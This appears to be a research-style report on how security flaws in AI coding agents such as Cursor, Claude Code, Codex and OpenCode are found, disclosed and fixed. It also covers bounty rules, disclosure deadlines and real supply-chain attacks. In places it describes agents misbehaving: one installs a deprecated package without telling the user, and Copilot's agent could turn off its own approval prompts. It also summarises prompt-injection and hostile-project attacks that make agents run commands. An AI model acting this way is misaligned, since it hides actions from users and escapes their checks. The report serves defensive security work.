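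Some rejections under the Anthropic rules also have nothing to do with the threat model. The company was working on a general fix for bypasses of Claude Code's approval prompts, and warned researchers that it would probably close new reports about them as duplicates. It pays one bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause. Anthropic may therefore reject a report of a flaw that it accepts and is already fixing. It can also pay $100, at its discretion, for a report that leads it only to describe a risk in its documentation, which lets it credit a finding that it regards as the user's responsibility.

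Mindgard argues that a bounty's scope and the safety of customers are separate questions, and Cursor's conduct supports this. Cursor fixed the flaws that Mindgard and Manifold reported even though it considered both reports ineligible. It published no advisory for either, so customers had to learn about the risk from the researchers or the press. A vendor can reasonably refuse to pay for reports about hostile projects, but it could still publish an advisory whenever such a report leads it to change its product.

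## When do the details of a flaw become public?

Whoever finds a flaw decides when to publish its details, unless a contract or a bounty programme's rules remove that choice. The vendor controls the repair and usually the official notice. Cursor's customers, for example, learned about the flaws that Mindgard and Manifold found because the researchers published them.

The disclosure of a flaw in OpenAI's Codex went as intended. Five researchers at Compass Security found the flaw for the hacking contest Pwn2Own, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). OpenAI received the report on June 2, 2026 and issued a corrected version. The advisory came out by agreement on September 10, 100 days after the report. The flaw has a CVE even though the victim had to open a malicious folder, a condition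 Cursor gives as a reason for rejecting reports.

### Who decides at each step

The finder chooses when to report a flaw, but the vendor can't act until somebody there reads the report. A developer of the open-source agent OpenCode who posts as thdxr said the finder of an earlier flaw had written to an address nobody monitored. The developer added that the team was receiving hundreds of issues a day and was still learning how CVEs work.

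The vendor then triages the report, sometimes with help from a company such as HackerOne, and writes the fix. If the product is closed-source, the vendor also decides when outsiders can see the change, whereas anyone can read an open-source fix as soon as the maintainers publish it. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, therefore considers a public code change usually equivalent to disclosure, even if the maintainers never mention security.

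Vendors write their own advisories and normally request the CVE, but other organisations can issue one, so a vendor that doesn't want a CVE can't always prevent it. NVD's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026), the US government vulnerability database's entry for an OpenCode flaw, lists GitHub as the source. VulnCheck issued the number for Cursor's Git flaw on Windows.

If a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, Project Zero immediately publishes the details with the label "WontFix". It reasons that a vendor who says the report isn't a security problem has no grounds for secrecy, and it found that this policy led vendors to triage more carefully. Manifold similarly published its Cursor findings 12 days after Cursor closed the report.

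### Why 90 days became the norm

Google (2010) described the two main positions on disclosure. Supporters of telling the vendor first argued that users are safer if a patch exists before attackers learn the details. Supporters of full disclosure answered that attackers may already be using the flaw, so users need to know at once. They also argued that publicity makes vendors work faster. Google noted that there was no consensus on which policy was safer.

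For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose when to publish a flaw's details. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Google's Project Zero team responded by setting the date itself and including it in the first message to the vendor. It chose 90 days as a period that would be "ambitious, fair, and realistically achievable", based on its judgement of what vendors could manage, not on an estimate of how long a flaw stays secret.

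Vendors mostly met the deadline. Between February 2015 and July 2025, they fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Other teams, including Facebook's researchers in 2020, copied the approach, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*. In 2026, Tech Brew's *the mythos black box opens* still described 90 days as the typical deadline.

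Project Zero adopted the "90 + 30" rule in 2021, after its previous policy did not speed up fixes much. In 2020, it had begun waiting the full 90 days to publish details even when a fix came early, as ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* reported. It hoped vendors would ship fixes sooner so that users had time to install them before the details came out. According to a 2021 post by Project Zero's Tim Willis, quoted in thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Google project zero 30 day grace period security bugs*, vendors did not speed up much and still worried about publication before most users had updated. The new rule separated the two periods, allowing up to 90 days for writing the fix and 30 more for installing it.

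Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if a vendor fixed a flaw within 90 days, the team published the details 30 days after the fix. A fix on day 47 meant publication on day 77, and a fix on day 83 meant publication on day 113. If the vendor missed the deadline and no fix was expected soon, the team published on day 90. In July 2025, Willis announced that the team would also name the affected product and the deadline within about a week of each report, without technical details, so that companies building on the product would know a fix was coming.

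### The November 2026 changes

Project Zero replaced this rule on November 13, 2026, and Anthropic shortened its own deadlines three days later. Under the new Project Zero rule, which Silvanovich (2026) calls "Full X" in *Policy and Disclosure*, Project Zero publishes a flaw's details X days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The details about Anthropic come from its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) and from the policy itself, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

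| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days now, 60 from February 2, 2027, 30 from January 3, 2028 | for reports from January 1, 2027: 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others (previously 90 for all) |
| Wait after a fix | none (previously 30 days) | 30 days before full technical details (previously 45) |
| Extra time | no grace period; rare exceptions, as for hardware | 14 days on request if a fix is progressing |
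| Flaws that attackers already exploit | separate Google policy, 7 days | 7 days, as before |

The first stage of Project Zero's change is milder than it looks. The vendors in the two examples, who fixed their flaws on days 47 and 83, would now both face publication on day 90. Vendors that fix a flaw within 60 days get more time before publication than under the old rule, and only slower vendors get less. The 30-day rule in 2028 will be much harsher, because vendors will have 30 days to write the fix and get users to install it, and the old rule allowed that long for installation alone.

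Project Zero also stopped basing its publication dates on whether a flaw was fixed. Agreeing on that with a vendor could take several rounds of messages, and the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. A useful side effect is that vendors no longer get another 30 days of secrecy for a hasty patch within the deadline.

Anthropic's policy is somewhat unclear about when it will publish. In June 2026, VulnCheck complained that the policy seemed to contradict itself. In the new version, Anthropic still promises to publish details after the deadline or after a patch, "whichever comes first", but also to wait 30 days after a patch. Both can be true if Anthropic means to publish a short notice first and the full technical account later. Anthropic also generally accepts a maintainer's severity rating, so a maintainer who rates a flaw medium rather than high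 gets 15 more days. Project Zero ignores severity when setting dates because it affects the harm to users but not the chance that an attacker finds the flaw.

### Do the firms that test coding tools follow similar deadlines?

Both policies cover flaws that Project Zero and Anthropic report to others. They do not bind Mindgard or Pillar Security, and flaws that outsiders report in Claude Code generally fall under a separate policy. Anthropic took 36, 19 and 61 days to fix the three Claude Code flaws that Check Point found. Under the standard it will apply to other people's software in 2027, it would have fixed one or two of them on time, depending on their severity.

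The published timelines for coding tools vary widely.

| Finder and tool | Days from first report to publication | State of the fix at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Mindgard, Antigravity | 6 | none |
| Manifold, Cursor's command-line agent | 21 | partial |
| Forever Security, Cursor's browser | 49 | fixed |
| Pillar Security, OpenCode | 51 | fixed |
| Forever Security, Codex's browser | 94 | none |
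| Compass Security, Codex | 100 | fixed |
| Pillar Security, Antigravity | 103 | fixed |
| Wiz, Augment | 146 | none announced |
| Mindgard, Cursor | 211 | fixed, according to Cursor, but not announced |

Even one firm can wait very different lengths of time before publishing. Mindgard waited 6 days in one case, 83 days for its Cline findings and 211 days in another case. The vendor's behaviour seems to have mattered more in these cases than any fixed period. Mindgard spent most of the 211 days trying to get an answer from Cursor, and a deadline in its first email would have told Cursor when the details would be published if it didn't reply. Project Zero recommends deadlines to other researchers, partly because vendors sometimes prioritise its reports over those without a deadline.

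### Is 30 days too short?

The main argument for shorter deadlines is that keeping a flaw secret protects users less than it used to. Anthropic's old policy assumed that two people would rarely find the same flaw, but when one AI model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic says it is already seeing more rediscovery. Five of Manifold's eight reports of the GitSpawn flaws in coding agents came back as duplicates (paddo, 2026, *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*), which fits this account. But the Git weakness was old, so the overlap may be smaller for subtler flaws.

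Attackers can also work backwards from a patch to the flaw by comparing the old and new versions. Silvanovich writes that AI has made this so fast that defenders should assume an attack can follow a patch immediately, a model she calls "reasonable, though imperfect". If she is right, withholding the details for a month after a fix mainly keeps them from defenders. Anthropic evidently doesn't fully accept this, since it kept a 30-day wait to give users time to update.

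Maintainers bear the extra pressure. In the mailing list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Walton (2026) quotes the open-source developer Jeremy Stanley on "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using AI to search for flaws. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Silvanovich answered that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw Project Zero reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31.

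Anthropic's results are less encouraging. By November 2, it knew of patches for only 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported to open-source projects (Anthropic, 2026). Some of those reports were recent, and Anthropic may not have heard about every patch. The two organisations also send very different numbers of reports, and a project that can fix one well-documented flaw in a month may not be able to fix fifty. Anthropic says it agrees on a pace with a project before sending a large batch, and it includes a suggested patch where it can. That probably helps maintainers more than an extra two weeks to fix the flaws would.

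Vendors warned Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers before vendors had sped up their repairs, and this was the main reason for the gradual schedule. They also said that strict deadlines could lead a vendor to fix a flaw with a deadline before a worse one without, or to stop trying if it could not meet the date. A short deadline may also produce poor fixes, and Project Zero has seen first patches that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw. Incomplete fixes are already common in coding tools without any 30-day rule, as with the Git flaw that returned in Claude Code, so haste is at most one cause.

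The hardest case is a flaw that is still unfixed when the deadline passes. Project Zero has long argued that publishing a few such flaws barely helps attackers, because its reports usually describe only one of the several flaws an attack needs, and turning that into a working attack takes a lot of work. This defence is weaker for coding tools. Most of their published flaws are design flaws and logic errors, which Project Zero itself says attackers prefer because they need little extra work. For example, if a hostile project can run a command when somebody opens it, the attacker has little left to build.

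The same simplicity makes these flaws easy for others to find and often easy to fix. So 30 days seems a reasonable limit when a tool fails to check a file or a setting. That limit suits prompt injection less well, because vendors have no complete fix to ship, and publication can only push them to strengthen the barriers around the model.

A deadline also has to be credible. Project Zero had extended 10 of 2,103 deadlines by July 2025. Anthropic has been much less strict. In June 2026, VulnCheck counted 10 findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without publication, with 168 more due the next month. In November, Anthropic said it still held overdue reports of high and critical flaws and gave the maintainers another 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* pointed out that these flaws had already passed a deadline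 three times as long. Waiting may have been kind to the maintainers, but it gives others less reason to expect Anthropic to enforce the new deadline.

### Duplicates and automatic publication

Google's bounty programme now receives 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long, because researchers also use AI agents to write the reports. Staff therefore have to read more text to get less new information. In response, GitHub has lowered its rates, Google has closed part of its open-source programme and Intel has ended cash rewards. According to HackerOne, Anthropic pays only for the first of several matching reports, and only if Anthropic can fully reproduce it.

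Duplicate reports are a nuisance for triage, but if three people independently report the same flaw within a month, an attacker may well have found it too. A vendor could therefore choose to fix that flaw first, and a finder who learns of a duplicate has a reason to publish sooner. Neither Project Zero nor Anthropic automatically shortens its deadline when a second finder appears. The second finder earns nothing for staying quiet, which makes it harder to keep a flaw secret.

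Google has decided to publish reports itself if researchers submit them to its main bounty programme on or after December 1, 2026 and they earn $10,000 or more. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix and at least 7 days after it issues the reward and notifies the researcher. Researchers can stay anonymous and suggest edits. Google expects to publish the first reports in early 2027 and hopes other companies will publish every report they reward.

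This will show outsiders what a successful report looks like and prevent some silent fixes. It won't help anyone judge Google's rejections, because a report like Mindgard's on Antigravity, which Google closed and reopened without announcing an outcome, never reaches the threshold. The waiting period also starts with the fix, so Google could leave a flaw unfixed indefinitely without triggering the rule. Project Zero, another Google team, publishes other vendors' unfixed flaws on a set date. Researchers who report to Google can still publish on their own, and Google asks only for reasonable notice.

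### Two fixes without an advisory

Pillar Security reported a flaw in OpenCode to its maker, Anomaly, on August 29, 2026. The flaw, described in The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026), affected developers signing in to MCP servers on Windows. The server supplies the web address for the sign-in page, and OpenCode put this address into a system command without neutralising special characters, so a hostile server could run its own command on the developer's machine.

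Anomaly fixed the flaw on September 28, 30 days after the report, by updating a component whose makers had already corrected the problem. Someone had reported the risk in that component in 2023, but OpenCode had stayed on an older release. Anomaly described the change as a refactor of the code that opens the browser. It issued no advisory, requested no CVE, and did not mention security in the release notes. When Pillar asked it to reconsider, Anomaly replied that malicious MCP servers fall outside its threat model, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

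That position is partly reasonable, because the developer chose the server and has to start the sign-in. Pillar's proposed severity score of 9.8 also looks high for an attack that requires both steps. But a server can become malicious after the developer adds it, for instance if somebody takes it over or buys its lapsed domain. A nearly identical flaw in another program, mcp-remote, received a CVE in 2025. Anomaly had also published advisories for other code-execution flaws in OpenCode, one of them fixed in August, so it already knew how to issue one.

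Manifold reported a flaw in Cursor's command-line agent on July 20, with a demonstration project and a screen recording. On July 23, Cursor shipped a build that waited for the trust prompt before running a project's setup command, and on July 29 it closed the report as "informative". Infosecurity Magazine reports that Cursor published no advisory and left the build out of its July changelog, although it had twice published advisories for the same kind of flaw.

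The fix was also incomplete. When Manifold published on August 10, it said the sandbox gap remained in current builds, so commands could still run outside the sandbox even when a developer had turned it on. Because Cursor had closed the report, outsiders had no official record of which part it had fixed.

Anthropic may have done something similar. According to Machine Brief's *Silent Fixes in Claude Code Reveal AI Security Gaps*, the researcher Aonan Guan reported two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox, and Anthropic fixed them without an advisory or CVE. That article is a secondhand summary, so this case is less certain than the other two.

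### What users lose without an advisory

The flaw has no CVE, so security scanners don't warn companies that run the vulnerable OpenCode versions, 1.0.137 to 1.18.32. A company that has heard about the flaw has to check its version number by hand. A developer deciding whether to update sees only a routine change to the browser code.

Attackers don't need an advisory to find the flaw, because OpenCode's source code is public. They can compare the two versions and ask an AI model what changed. If Silvanovich is right about how quickly this works, a fix without an advisory leaves attackers better informed than the people who need to install it. The missing advisory also makes it harder for makers of similar tools to learn that they should check for the same mistake.

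The number of alerts security teams receive is a good reason to write short advisories with honest severity ratings. VulnCheck counted 100,000 new flaws across all software in 2026, more than double the previous year's total, and each extra notice takes time to handle. Vendors could also point out that many users install updates automatically. But neither argument justifies withholding advisories from companies that approve each update by hand, because those customers are the most likely to be running an old version.

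In some cases nobody remains to publish a fix or a notice. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes a Glow Labs study of sessions in which coding agents installed or suggested abandoned MCP servers. In 98% of those sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the server's name from its training data. Glow found four high-severity flaws in such servers, and none of the flaws has a CVE. The worst lets an attacker run commands on the developer's machine. The maintainers of the server with that flaw had archived it in May 2025 and said no fix would come, but they offered to consider marking the package as deprecated so that users would get a warning. In one session, however, an agent read that an abandoned package was deprecated and installed it anyway without telling the user.

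## How fast are serious flaws being found and fixed?

A flaw in a coding tool usually enters the official record only if someone publishes an advisory or a CVE for it. Anomaly fixed OpenCode's sign-in flaw without either, so the totals below omit it. Researchers have still found serious flaws in all the leading tools, and they found them much sooner after launch in the newer ones.

| Tool | Launch | An early serious flaw | Advisories or CVEs |
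|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | June 2021 (preview) | August 2025: the agent could turn off its own approval prompts | at least 1 CVE |
| Cursor | 2023 | August 2025: code execution, scored 8.5 | 33 advisories by July 15, 2026 |
| Claude Code | February 2025 (preview) | mid-2025: other websites could connect to the tool | 34 CVEs by June 2026 |
| Codex | April 2025 | September 2025: the agent could write outside its sandbox | at least 4 CVEs |
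| Gemini CLI | June 2025 | July 2025: hostile commands could pass as approved ones | at least 1 advisory, scored 10.0 |
| OpenCode | 2025 | early 2026: code execution | 2 CVEs by August 2026 |
| Antigravity | November 18, 2025 | November 25, 2025: a planted command ran at every launch | no total; Google fixed at least one flaw without a CVE |

The figures for Copilot, Codex and Gemini CLI include only individual flaws with a public record, so the real totals are probably higher.

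The gap between launch and an early serious flaw was four years for Copilot, about two years for Cursor, four months for Claude Code and a week for Antigravity. The shorter gaps don't show that the newer tools are worse. In 2021 Copilot only suggested code, so an outsider had little to gain by misleading it. By the time Google released Antigravity, researchers could try attacks that had already worked on other editors.

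The Cursor flaw in the table was one of two published within a week. According to Tenable, a security company, Aim Security reported it to Cursor on July 7, 2025 and published it on August 1. Check Point reported the other on July 16 and published it on August 5.

Claude Code has the most detailed public list of flaws. In spring 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for @anthropic-ai/claude-code in npm* listed 20 advisories from a period of about nine months. Eighteen were high severity, one moderate and one low. Seven had appeared in the latest month. That could mean researchers were finding flaws faster, or only that Anthropic had published several advisories at once.

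### What the counts measure

Databases can give different CVE counts for the same product. In June 2026, Radical Notion's *cursor Vulnerabilities* listed 23 CVEs for Cursor, while *cursor — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories* listed 33. The larger list also includes "related components", which may explain the difference.

Radical Notion has two entries for Claude Code under different spellings. *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* lists 34 CVEs, and *Anthropic claude code Vulnerabilities* lists 26. Most of the 26 are probably also among the 34, so adding the two totals would count many flaws twice.

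The counts also depend on how many people are looking for flaws. Claude Code has the most users of any coding agent in the JetBrains survey and also one of the longest lists of CVEs. OpenCode has far fewer users and, according to Radical Notion's *anomalyco opencode Vulnerabilities*, only two CVEs. Their average severity is 9.1, against 7.1 for Claude Code and 7.7 for Cursor, but an average of two flaws means little. These numbers don't show that OpenCode is either the safest or the most dangerous of the three.

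*Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) classified about 3,900 bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI by cause. Permissions and security accounted for 160 of them, or 4.1%, with 93 in Claude Code, 57 in Codex and 10 in Gemini CLI. These counts don't show that Claude Code handles permissions worse, because the study also covered far more Claude Code bugs of other kinds. Claude Code had only 20 advisories at about the same time, so most of its 93 bugs evidently never became advisories. Some may not have affected security, such as when a tool refuses an action it should allow.

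A vendor's advisory count depends partly on its willingness to publish. Cursor's 33 advisories left out the Git flaw that Mindgard reported. Mindgard also reported that command-line agents keep trusting a folder after its settings change. Mindgard says OpenAI closed the report as informational and Google called the behaviour intended. Neither company's count went up. A vendor that rejects reports can therefore have a shorter list than one that accepts them, even if their products have the same flaws.

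Vendors can also respond very differently to the same research. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) compares the responses to Novee's attacks on build systems. Anthropic issued a CVE, Google changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust, and OpenAI hardened its own build jobs and documented the rules file as untrusted input. A user comparing CVE totals would learn almost nothing about how the three products performed in that research.

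It's also unclear what should count as one flaw. Plugin4Shell was the same mistake in four agents, so it could result in four CVEs, and IDEsaster's 24 CVEs came from a smaller number of attack techniques. About eight of the 20 advisories for Claude Code alone concern shell commands worded so that its safety check misjudged them. These arguably share one weakness, because the tool tries to predict what a command will do from its text. If Anthropic had replaced the whole check after the first report, its list would be shorter.

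CVE totals also count minor and dangerous flaws equally. One early Cursor flaw listed on releasealert.dev, with a severity score of only 3.8, let other programs on a Mac use the camera or microphone if the user had given Cursor access. An attacker needed to be running a program on the machine already, which makes the flaw much less worrying than one triggered when a developer opens a folder.

Severity scores are an imperfect remedy because they depend on who assigns them. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists the Cursor flaw reported by Mindgard at 8.8 on the older version of the CVSS scale and 8.7 on the newer one. GitHub gave nearly the same weakness in its own tool a low severity rating. Those who find flaws tend to score them high, as Pillar Security did when it proposed 9.8 for the OpenCode flaw.

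None of the CVEs that Radical Notion listed for Claude Code, Cursor or OpenCode was in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. This is only partly reassuring, because CISA requires reliable evidence of an attack before adding a flaw, and a developer whose keys leak through a coding tool may never find out how it happened.

### Repair time in five cases

For five well-publicised flaws, both the date of the report and the date of a fix are public.

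| Finder and tool | Reported | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, Cursor's command-line agent | July 20, 2026 | July 23, 2026 (in part) | 3 |
| Forever Security, Cursor's browser | September 10, 2026 | October 1, 2026 | 21 |
| Pillar Security, OpenCode | August 29, 2026 | September 28, 2026 | 30 |
| Pillar Security, Antigravity | January 7, 2026 | February 28, 2026 | 52 |
| Mindgard, Cursor's editor | December 15, 2025 | July 13, 2026 | 210 |

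The median repair time is 30 days. The mean is (3 + 21 + 30 + 52 + 210) / 5, or about 63 days, which is longer than four of the five repairs took. Those same four fixes would have met either a 90-day or a 60-day deadline, and three would have met a 30-day deadline. OpenCode's fix arrived on the thirtieth day, so if it had taken one more day, only two would have met the 30-day deadline.

One slow repair accounts for most of the mean. If Cursor had taken 40 days to fix the flaw Mindgard found, the mean would have been about 29 days and the median would still have been 30. The median therefore better describes a typical case, but it hides the slow repair, which left Cursor's users exposed for seven months.

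Two of the five figures are also doubtful. The 210-day figure is based on a date a spokesperson gave, and Cursor has not said which version first included the fix, so the repair may have taken longer.

The three-day repair time for Manifold's report is too short if only a complete repair counts, because the sandbox gap was still open on August 10. Counting the flaw as unfixed until Cursor closed that gap would put the median between 30 and 52 days, depending on the closing date.

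### Adding the cases that are missing

All five cases are flaws that vendors fixed and somebody publicised. Adding more fixed flaws gives a slightly better picture. Anthropic took 19, 36 and 61 days to fix the flaws in Check Point's three reports on Claude Code. Amazon took 83 days to fix the flaw that Wiz called GhostApproval, and Google took 85.

Two other Cursor cases show how much one vendor's repair times can vary. SiliconANGLE's *Cyata flags agentic AI supply-chain risk in Cursor remote code execution bug* (2025) reports that within two days, Cursor patched a flaw in how it installed MCP servers. *The Agent Security Paradox*, by the pseudonymous researcher danusminimus, describes a flaw in how Cursor's agent handled commands it trusted. Cursor learned of this flaw on August 11, 2025, called it a "systemic issue" in September, and released a fix in January 2026, about five months after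 the report. A vendor can often correct a faulty installation step quickly, but changing which commands an agent may run without asking affects much more of the product, so a slow fix is not always a sign of neglect.

With these seven cases added, the median rises to 44 days. The mean stays at roughly 63, which is a coincidence.

The unfixed flaws change the result more. Only their minimum repair times are known, because a flaw still open 94 days after it was reported will take at least 94 days to fix. Four such cases have usable dates. Zero Day Initiative (2026) published a Codex flaw 63 days after reporting it, following OpenAI's reply that the flaw was not in the default product. A flaw that Forever Security reported in the Codex browser was still open after 94 days. Windsurf had announced no fix for GhostApproval after 128 days, and Augment had announced none after 146 days.

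| Cases | Median repair time | Mean | Fixed within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five publicised fixes | 30 days | 63 days | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Twelve fixes | 44 days | 62–65 days | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Twelve fixes and four unfixed flaws | at least 62 days | unknown | 5 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 10 or 11 of 16 |

The median at least doubles between the first row and the last, and the share that would meet a 30-day deadline falls from 60% to 31%. The mean in the last row can't be calculated until vendors fix all four remaining flaws. Leaving them out would be misleading, because a vendor that never fixes anything would disappear from the statistics, while one that fixes flaws slowly would raise the average.

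These sixteen cases are not a representative sample. They leave out Mindgard's Antigravity report, for which Google never announced an outcome, and many reports that vendors rejected. They probably also leave out many quick fixes that nobody wrote about, and including those would lower the median. It is hard to tell which omission is larger.

A fairer method is to report one flaw to every affected vendor and follow them all, including those that do nothing. Wiz's GhostApproval research came close to this. Of the six vendors, Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed the flaw within 90 days, the old standard deadline. Cursor's fix must have come within 62 days of Wiz's report, because it was in version 3.0 and Mindgard was already testing a later version on April 30. Augment and Windsurf missed the deadline, and Anthropic and Wiz disagree about when Claude Code began to warn users.

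Fix times for coding tools are also hard to compare with those for other software. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on AI and software flaws, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. For fixed flaws, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The figures for coding-tool vendors are much shorter, at 30 or 44 days, but the release dates in *SoK* are probably when the advisories were published, so its figures can include a wait after the fix.

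When coding tools are also timed from report to publication, most of the advantage disappears. The fully fixed flaws in the earlier list of disclosure timelines took 49, 51, 100, 103 and 211 days to become public, a median of 100. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) describes a second Codex flaw from the same contest, which also became public after 100 days. There is no sign here that makers of coding tools are unusually slow or quick.

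### More reports than maintainers can handle

Flaws in coding tools are a tiny part of a much larger increase in reported software flaws. VulnCheck counted 100,000 CVEs across all software in 2026, and attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%, according to Hackaday. Even if every CVE for Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode dated from 2026, the three tools together would account for fewer than one in a thousand of the 100,000.

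The increase also affects coding tools indirectly, because they rely on open-source components that need repairs of their own, as OpenCode's sign-in flaw showed.

Anthropic's dashboard gives the clearest figures on how well open-source projects keep up. It covers flaws that Claude models found in other people's software, not flaws in Claude Code. On November 2, 2026, the stages were:

| Stage | Findings |
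|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic and its partners reported to projects | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that projects had patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 629 |

The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, and the patches amount to 12% of the reports. The share of real flaws patched may be a little higher, because 3,225 of the reports went directly to maintainers without an outside check and may include false alarms. The firms confirmed 94% of the reviewed group as real, but that figure includes flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because the affected code is hard to reach. The patch count also doesn't measure how many people have installed the patches.

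The dashboard lists more CVEs and GitHub advisories (733) than patches (629), but some maintainers shipped fixes without an advisory. Some flaws have an identifier but no fix, and a single flaw can have both a CVE and a GitHub advisory. Using the number of CVEs to estimate the number of fixes would therefore miss some fixes and count some flaws that haven't been fixed.

The bottleneck in June was checking the findings and reporting them to maintainers. By then Anthropic had reported 1,596 of 23,019 candidate flaws, and VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that working through the rest at that pace would take about 2.4 years. Anthropic has since reported about 3,500 more, but its models have found new candidates faster than it reports them, and the number not yet reported has grown from about 21,400 to about 32,900. Many of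 these may be duplicates or not flaws at all.

Garrity also criticised the dashboard's accompanying ledger for leaving out the CVSS details behind its severity ratings. Anthropic had acknowledged that Claude rated its own findings as more severe than outside reviewers did. The dashboard now lets readers filter by who made the assessment (Claude, the outside firm or the maintainer), which makes that bias easier to see.

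Other bulk reporting has had similar results. By November, the Patch the Planet programme had reported 2,118 flaws, and projects had fixed 506 of them, or 24%, according to *SoK*. That share is twice Anthropic's, but a programme's fix rate depends heavily on how recent its reports are. A programme that sent most of its reports last month would have a low rate even if maintainers worked quickly.

These rates don't apply directly to coding tools, because Cursor, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have paid security staff and one product to repair, while a volunteer may look after a project alone. But if AI models start producing hundreds of reports about each coding tool, a vendor that now fixes a flaw in 30 days may no longer be able to.

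By one measure, attackers have not sped up noticeably. Among flaws that CISA added to its catalogue within 90 days of their CVE records, *SoK* found that the median time from record to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. So if attackers are interested in a flaw, a 30-day repair time gives users little protection once the flaw is public.

### Flaws in the code that the tools write

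Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* (2026) lists 78 CVEs that the researchers traced to AI-written code between May 1, 2025 and March 24, 2026, 43 of them high or critical. This count is easy to confuse with the ones above because the dashboard names Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot, but it lists them as the tools that wrote the faulty code.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* describes how researchers trace flaws to AI tools. They start with a public vulnerability record, find the change that fixed the flaw, and trace the code's history back to the change that introduced it. If that earlier change has an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author label or a bot's email address, they flag the flaw. AI agents then help investigate the flagged cases. The team tracks about 50 tools.

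The result is a minimum. The researchers scanned 46,831 advisories but could trace only the 24% that came with a fix. Developers can also remove an AI tool's signature, or paste in code from a chat window, which leaves no signature. A tool that consistently signs its code will therefore have more flaws attributed to it than one that doesn't, even if both write equally good code.

The dashboard includes a high-severity flaw in MyTube, in code generated by Claude Code. The flaw let someone who had not logged in become an administrator. It put people who ran MyTube at risk, rather than developers who use Claude Code.

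## Are the tools getting safer?

Repeated mistakes, default settings and successful real attacks are better evidence of progress than counts of known flaws, which also rise when more people look for them. So far, old mistakes keep coming back in new versions, some changes have made default settings stricter while others have made them looser, and the known attacks are too few and too varied to show a trend.

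Attacks through project settings are the clearest example of a repeated flaw. In May 2026 Liu and colleagues listed cases in five tools, and in September Manifold was still finding the Git version. When a flaw repeats at a new company, that company may only be learning what older ones already know. Repeats inside one company are harder to excuse, and both Cursor and Anthropic have had them. Researchers try known tricks first, though, so the public record probably overstates the share of flaws that are repeats.

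### Real attacks

Two attacks reached developers through official channels. The destructive prompt that a hacker planted in Amazon's Q extension in July 2025 stayed available for two days. On October 29, 2026, an attacker got a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension into Cursor's marketplace. It was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time and affected up to 5,000 users, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*.

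The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). It put the attacker's login key on the developer's machine, opened a connection the attacker could log in through, and set itself to restart after a reboot. It also sent out a description of the machine, with the names, but not the contents, of up to 40 stored values that looked like passwords or cloud keys. From the names, the attacker could tell which victims were worth returning to.

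The attacker could not log in to most of the machines. The planted key works only if the computer accepts remote logins, and the extension usually lacked the administrator rights needed to turn them on. On Macs, a bug in the malicious code often made it skip that step anyway. The extension still planted the key, and its restart mechanism and reports to the attacker worked, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026). The operating system and the attacker's own mistake limited the harm, and the coding tools did little to limit it.

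It is less clear how the attacker got in. The security firm Phorion said it had found the malicious version on Open VSX, a public catalogue of editor extensions that Cursor relies on. Ax Sharma of Manifold disputes that Open VSX was affected and says the tampered copy was in Cursor's own marketplace. Anthropic told Microsoft that nobody had broken into its systems. Cursor changed its access keys and rebuilt the marketplace, which is consistent with a stolen key but doesn't prove that a key was stolen.

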